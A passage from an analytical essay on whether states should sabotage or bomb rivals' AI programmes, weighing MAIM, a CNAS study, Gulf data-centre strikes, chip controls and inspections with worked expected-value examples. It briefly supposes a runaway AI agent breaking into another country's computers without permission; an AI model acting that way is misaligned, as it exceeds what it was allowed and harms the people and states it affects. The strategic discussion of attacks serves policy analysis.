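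Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat only at the riskiest kinds of development. This is their best reply, as an invented example shows. Suppose B's ordinary AI programme is worth 50 units to it, superintelligence would be worth 150, and a successful attack would leave B with nothing. If A threatens all advanced AI work, B gets nothing by stopping, so it should carry on even if it has only a 10 per cent chance of escaping the attack. If A threatens only a recursion, B can keep its 50 units by staying short of one, so it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above one in three. But A must be able to tell a recursion from ordinary research, so Arnold's objection still applies.

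Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM would lack two things that helped MAD work: reliable retaliation and certainty about who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither. A would disrupt B's project because it found the project threatening, without waiting for B to attack, and the project would suffer whether or not B knew who was responsible. They are right about the damage, but they also say that early attacks can warn B that it has crossed a line. A warning is of little use if B does not know who sent it or takes the damage for an accident.

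Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, though such attacks are preventive in the terms used here, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. With this comparison they answer the complaint that MAIM does not resemble MAD, but they also expose a larger problem, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both can. They were writing five months before the second war with Iran began.

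Rehman and his colleagues also object that a threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bidding for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. The strength of this answer depends on whether superintelligence would bring total dominance. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power could still retaliate, B's project would not threaten A's survival, and bombing it would be much harder to justify.

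Critics also doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. This makes preparation likely, but a president would still have to give the order. American officers prepared a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants in 1963, but no president ordered the attack.

### Enforcing a treaty with air strikes

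The best-known proposal to use force against AI development came two years before MAIM. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium. Abecassis notes that this assumes members could detect dangerous work and that destroying the data centre would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

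Under Yudkowsky's plan, the members would have given up the technology themselves, which removes the suspicion that they were attacking to win a race, provided they kept their own promises. States could also set a moratorium's limits early. Abecassis would prefer them to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than automated research. However, states would have to postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

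A credible threat of force might help states reach an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations. This is a reasonable answer to the commitment problem, but only if members would carry out the threat. They might ignore a violation by a friend or an important trading partner.

The danger of enforcing the agreement would depend greatly on the target. If the United States and China both belonged to it, they could bomb a single data centre in a small country with little fear of nuclear war. Kennedy hoped for a similar advantage when he sought Soviet consent to an attack on China. But if the violator was China or the United States, a treaty might make the attack seem more legitimate to other countries, but it would not make nuclear retaliation less destructive. A country that had never joined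 could also say it had broken no promise, unlike Iran, which is a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What the CNAS study proposed

In August 2026 an American study, *Superpowers and AGI*, brought these ideas to a much wider audience. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official who works on Asian security at CNAS. The study makes nine recommendations, and bombing is not among them. One is that the United States should hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to set up diplomatic channels on AI with China and US allies, to track the resources that go into AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

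The study discusses bombing as an option. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes that a state could try to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His final option is to attack with missiles and bombs, which would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". TechRadar also quotes his warning that bombing "would cross a major threshold". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, citing the website Futurism, quotes him as noting that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Because Stokes refers to "the leading state", the same reasoning could apply to a Chinese attack on the United States.

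TechRadar's headline presented this list of options as advice to bomb China. The South China Morning Post's headline, which the blog *Quick Luddite Notes* reproduces, said someone had "urged" the United States "to consider military strikes". This is more accurate, because Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, went further than the Post and described strikes as a recommendation.

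The misreading also hid CNAS's argument that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. According to the study, a state would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. An official who believed this would have less reason to risk war to stop China.

A scenario exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, and it might make one less likely by showing officials how little they would know. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises that RAND has run, in which participants faced an acute national security crisis linked to AI, with someone playing the national security adviser. An exercise on attacking China could reveal what evidence American officials would demand before they acted. It would reveal much less about how Chinese leaders would respond, because the players could only guess.

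The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the study "highly inflammatory" and wrote that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped to found CNAS, and suggested that some of its ideas might enter government policy. The newspaper acknowledged that Stokes had conceded the danger of military escalation, but still treated the study as evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had turned into "fantasies of force".

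The article blurs the difference between discussing strikes and advocating them, and its angry tone is weak evidence of how China's leaders would react to an actual attack. But its argument about targets deserves an answer. If a government can label any supercomputer, chip plant, power grid or communications hub a strategic threat, the list of possible targets has no obvious end. Vaynman and Volpe's point that AI's military and civilian uses are closely entangled raises much the same worry.

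### Drones against data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported direct hits on two facilities in the Emirates and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to data centres in other regions. According to TechRadar, which describes the weapons as missiles, the strikes also knocked some American military systems offline.

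These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are physically vulnerable. A data centre needs power and cooling as well as intact computers, so an attacker can interrupt its work without destroying most of the machines. Iran also carried out these attacks without an air force that could compete with those of its enemies.

Iran's strikes stopped some services in one place for a time, and TechRadar cites the strikes as a sign that bombing can be fairly effective in neutralising AI systems. Stopping a country from developing AI is a much larger task. Amazon could direct customers to its many other data centres outside the war zone, and American AI companies kept their researchers, their saved models and nearly all of their chips. To halt their work, Iran would have had to hit many large sites in the United States and keep them from reopening.

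The Gulf strikes are also a poor guide to escalation. Iran was already at war when it launched them, and the targets were outside the United States, so the strikes show little about how Washington would respond to a peacetime attack on data centres in Virginia or Texas. Chinese leaders might also react more violently to an attack on the mainland than to the loss of servers a Chinese company rented in Malaysia.

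### The test for an American or Chinese attack

By the earlier test, a limited strike is worth making if *q* × *L* × *D* is greater than *C* + *r* × *E*. The table shows what each country could say about these quantities if it were considering an attack on the other's AI programme.

| Quantity | American attack on China | Chinese attack on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, confidence that the threat is real | Published models reveal some progress, but Chinese companies are hard to infiltrate | Poor security at American companies helps, but there are many of them to watch |
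| *L*, yearly cost of toleration | Unknown; from a weaker hand over Taiwan to foreign domination | Unknown; from a longer period of being behind to foreign domination |
| *D*, delay | Chips are scarce in China, but it would keep its published models and rented servers abroad | Probably shorter, because the United States has far more chips and can get new ones |
| *C*, cost of the attack itself | Aircraft, lost trade and angry allies | Much the same, with targets that are harder for Chinese forces to reach |
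| *r*, escalation risk | Unknown | Unknown |
| *E*, cost of the larger war | Possibly nuclear war | Possibly nuclear war |

*E* is the least uncertain of the six, because both countries know roughly what nuclear weapons would do to them. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating *r*, because no state has bombed the homeland of a nuclear-armed great power to stop it from developing a technology.

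An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the other unknowns. Suppose A is 50 per cent confident that the threat is real, and an attack would delay B's AGI by a year and a half. Suppose also that the attack would do 10 units of harm to A, and a nuclear war 10,000. If B's AGI would do A 5 units of harm a year, as someone who agrees with Fearon might think, the attack prevents an expected 3.75 units of harm. That is less than the 10 units it causes, so it fails the test even if the risk of escalation is zero.

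Suppose that B's AGI would bring domination, which does A 500 units of harm a year for twenty years, making it as bad in total as the nuclear war. The attack then prevents 375 units of harm, and A should attack if the escalation risk is below about 3.7 per cent. If A's confidence is only 32 per cent, as in the false-alarm example, the limit falls to 2.3 per cent. If A is 50 per cent confident but the delay is only two months, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. The limit is low even for a leader who expects domination, because delaying B's success prevents only a small part of the total harm.

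Covert sabotage would have to meet the same test. It might cost A only 2 units and be much less likely to lead to war than bombing, as Stokes suggests. But a three-month delay to B would justify it only if the escalation risk was below about 0.6 per cent.

The case for an attack improves if A can use the delay to reach an agreement. If the eighteen-month delay gave the two countries a 10 per cent chance of a lasting settlement that removed all the remaining harm, the limit on the escalation risk would rise from 3.7 per cent to about 8 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for something similar, since they want deterrence to hold until states can verify each other's restraint. But B would be negotiating with a country that had just bombed it, and might use the delay to move its surviving chips into fortified sites under military control.

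## Choices between attack and acceptance

State B can change several of the quantities in the test for an attack before State A decides, and A can change others, without either side using force.

### Three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack on an AI programme into three strategies. The target state can make the attack likely to fail, make it too harmful to the attacker, or make peace more attractive. In the test's terms, B would reduce the delay A can expect, raise the harm A would suffer, or lower A's cost of toleration.

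Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 50 per cent confident that B's programme is a threat. If it is, tolerating it would do A 20 units of harm a year. An attack would delay the programme by two years, so it would prevent an expected 20 units of harm. The attack itself would do A 5 units of harm and carry a 5 per cent risk of a war that would do another 200, for an expected loss of 15. A should attack, because the expected loss is smaller than the expected harm prevented.

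B could make the attack less effective by dispersing and hardening its data centres, hiding some of them, defending them against missiles, and keeping spare capacity in allied countries. If this halved the delay, the attack would prevent only 10 units and A should not attack. But B has to pay for most of this protection in advance, and A can attack whatever B leaves exposed, including chip factories, power lines, software and researchers. Protection also does little to deter an attack when A has almost nothing to lose by trying. If A would lose only half a unit by launching a cyberattack, with no real risk of war, it should try one even if the chance of preventing those 20 units is only 5 per cent.

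B could instead threaten to retaliate. Threatening to destroy A's data centres in return might not be enough, because a state that expects to lose the race may gladly give up its own programme to ruin the leader's. B would have to threaten something worse and make A believe it. Nuclear weapons probably do much to deter a large bombing campaign against either the United States or China, but a threat of nuclear war over a few damaged servers is hard to believe.

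The threat is weaker still against a covert attack. Suppose B threatens retaliation that would do A 20 units of harm. If A sees a 40 per cent chance that B would identify it and respond, the threat adds 8 units to the expected loss from attacking. That brings the loss to 23, compared with 20 from accepting the programme, so A does not attack. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the threat adds 4 units, and attacking still has the lower expected loss, at 19. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

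B could make peace more attractive to A by being open about its work, developing some AI jointly with A, or sharing the benefits. If A's expected harm fell from 20 units a year to 12, an attack would prevent only 12 and would not be worthwhile. Mueller thinks this approach may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military power to an insecure rival. The American government has limited control over this, since AI companies use such claims to attract investors.

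### Where the strategies conflict

B cannot fully protect its data centres if it also leaves them open to attack to reassure A, as MAIM would require. Sharing technology might make A less hostile but better able to attack. Forces that B builds for retaliation may also look to A like preparation for a first strike.

Openness can even make an attack more tempting, and Iran made a similar complaint when it refused to let inspectors return. In the example, suppose inspections lower the harm A suffers from tolerating the programme to 12 units a year, but also give A a list of targets that lengthens the delay an attack would cause to three and a half years. The attack now prevents 21 units of harm, more than before the inspections. If the inspections also reduce A's confidence that there is a threat to 30 per cent, the figure falls to 12.6 and A should hold back.

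Some measures avoid these conflicts. Mueller recommends better tools for tracing attacks and argues that many forms of resilience threaten nobody. Spare power supplies and backup copies of models are probably examples. However, private companies may refuse to pay for such protection if they do not expect an attack.

### Riding out a rival's success

A can make tolerating B's programme less harmful to itself by preparing for B to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The name recalls a nuclear force that can "ride out" an attack because enough of it would survive to retaliate. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever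 course the race takes, and to keep later options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

If such preparations cost A 3 units a year and reduced the harm from B's success from 20 units to 8, A would lose 11 units a year by tolerating B's programme. That total must include the spending, as Eisenhower recognised when he worried about the price of permanent readiness. The preparations would also make an attack on A less effective.

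Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a related strategy in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related disasters. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the other. He thinks this will be clear enough to leaders to ease any temptation to attack.

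This expectation may be wrong. If an intelligence recursion produced a decisive lead within months, defences that take years to build might come too late. But an attack would do harm without benefit if the programme posed no threat, whereas resilience would be useful even if the threat were smaller than A feared, since better cybersecurity also helps against criminals and runaway AI systems.

Preparations can still alarm a rival. Rubio justified attacking Iran partly by pointing to the missile "shield" it was building. A Chinese leader who saw American defences improving might likewise conclude that an attack would be harder later.

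### Can the leader promise restraint?

The leading state could also promise not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a *decisive strategic advantage*. A state with this advantage could get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure such an advantage is possible, but fear of it might still lead a rival to attack.

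The promise has the same commitment problem, since other countries might no longer be able to punish a breach. Patell and Guest add that intentions change. Even if a rival trusted the current president, it could not know who would be in office when the advantage arrived, or how that much power would change them.

States usually make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

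| Kind of cost | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the state breaks its promise | Public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Paid now, whatever happens | Research on making AI follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Paid later, whatever happens | Continued funding for that research | The same |
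| Paid now, recovered by keeping the promise | Valuable assets in another country's hands | Growth from AI may make the assets seem trivial |

The second kind fails because an aggressive state has even more reason to use it than a peaceful one. Suppose a peaceful United States would gain 100 units from reaching AGI without being attacked, and an aggressive one would gain 1,000. If giving up 50 units would prevent an attack, both should do it, so a rival can't infer from that choice which one it faces.

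Patell and Guest find the fourth kind more promising. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to capture them by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

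A stronger method would be to make abuse impossible, perhaps by building AI systems that refuse to assist it, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its refusal training. Even a harmless system might make scientific discoveries that lead to weapons, or help design a successor without the same limits.

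Congress could also take more control over the use of force. The Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025, so a new law requiring approval might reassure rivals a little. The law would need careful drafting, because one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

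None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States could and would destroy it, but a real rival would be less sure. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the rival expects to lose 100, so it should attack if that would prevent the loss and do it only 70 units of harm. If American restraint lowered the chance of use to 20 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 50 and the rival would do better not to attack. The United States might also need to keep its promise only until the rival caught up.

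### Chip controls as a middle course

Economic denial falls between these measures and an attack. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, saying it wanted to keep the chips from strengthening China's armed forces. Officials have also wanted to preserve the American lead in AI more generally.

The controls have never been a complete embargo. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said they had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own, and he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or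 three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*), which would keep China behind without cutting off its supply.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to close the loophole that let Chinese companies use American chips in other countries. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could also resume its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November.

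It is hard to say how much delay the controls have caused. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says they have "diminishing effectiveness". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite the controls. But a company can produce one good model with limited hardware and still lack the chips to serve millions of users or run thousands of experiments. The six-month lag in Chinese models therefore probably understates the effect of the chip shortage.

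Unlike a strike, the controls kill nobody and are easy to reverse. They also carry a smaller risk of war, and Washington can offer to relax them in a negotiation.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is the standard warning about economic denial. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and bought most of its oil from American companies. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Officials then refused to release money for oil, and Britain and the Dutch government-in-exile imposed their own restrictions. Japan's navy had oil reserves for perhaps two years, and every month of negotiation used up some of them. In early September Japanese leaders agreed to complete preparations for war by late October. They attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and soon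 moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Historians disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Dale Copeland emphasises Japan's fear of being cut off. Jonathan Utley argues that Roosevelt did not intend a complete cut-off and that officials turned his freeze into one, which would make it a case of inadvertent escalation. Waldo Heinrichs sees a more deliberate policy, meant partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Eri Hotta puts more responsibility on Japan's leaders, many of whom doubted that they could win but would not take the blame for backing down.

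These accounts are partly compatible. Before the freeze, Japan had already decided to move south and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Washington also wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and Japan refused. The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline, which helps explain why they chose war in 1941 instead of waiting, but it does not explain their ambitions.

Chip controls put less immediate pressure on China than an oil embargo would, because oil gets used up while chips keep working for years, even if newer ones outperform them. China also makes some chips of its own, and its army and economy can function without the best ones. Its few orders for the H200 chip suggest it is not desperate. It also has ways to retaliate short of war, such as withholding minerals.

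The comparison would be closer if Chinese leaders decided that AI would settle the balance of power and that the controls would make China lose. Mueller thinks they could then plausibly feel much as Japan's leaders did. Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. If China cannot buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories.

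### A channel for AI incidents

In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Then, in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI.

After another summit in late September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The White House set no date for opening the channel. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to reveal.

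In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one incident that could prompt use of the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without anyone's permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

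A working communication channel between rivals could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent's actions for a deliberate attack. It would be less useful against covert sabotage, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but news reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had talked about superintelligence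 without going into a definition.

The clearest result was a promise about military AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Bessent saying that the two leaders had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for cooperation to keep AI under human control. This promise might make an automated war less likely, but it does not limit how powerful either country's AI can become.

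### What inspectors would have to show

Inspections make toleration safer only if they are good at finding what A fears. In the first example, A should attack if it is more than about 38 per cent confident that B's programme is a threat. Suppose A starts at 50 per cent and inspectors find nothing wrong. If they had an 80 per cent chance of catching a dangerous project, A's confidence falls to about 17 per cent and A should hold back. If they had only a 30 per cent chance, A's confidence falls to 41 per cent and A should still attack.

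Patell and Guest argue that inspectors would have to show both that B's known AI systems lacked dangerous abilities or could not be used dangerously, and that B had no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems might require inspectors to track large numbers of chips and search for hidden data centres.

Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, which complicates arms control. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where inspectors cannot check compliance without learning secrets that the inspected state needs to protect. International inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but to judge a general AI model, they might need to see its algorithms, training data and how the government uses it. That could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

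Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states can control AI itself, and propose making its military uses easier to recognise. Armed forces could run their AI on separate networks and special hardware, or build in safety features and digital marks that civilian systems lack. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, would set the standards and exclude those who broke them. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets.

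The history of rockets suggests that military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. Early long-range missiles and space launchers looked much alike, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept many missiles in underground silos while space agencies launched from above ground. Each government had its own reason to build silos, because they protected missiles from attack. Armed forces could have a similar reason to run their AI on separate networks, which would be harder to hack and would also help distinguish military from civilian systems. A digital mark on military AI would be less useful to the armed forces, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave it off.

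Even honest marking would address only part of A's fear. A could learn which of B's weapons used AI, but not whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence. Inspectors would have to look inside the laboratory to learn that, or the two states would have to agree on limits that are easier to check, such as the number of advanced chips in one place.
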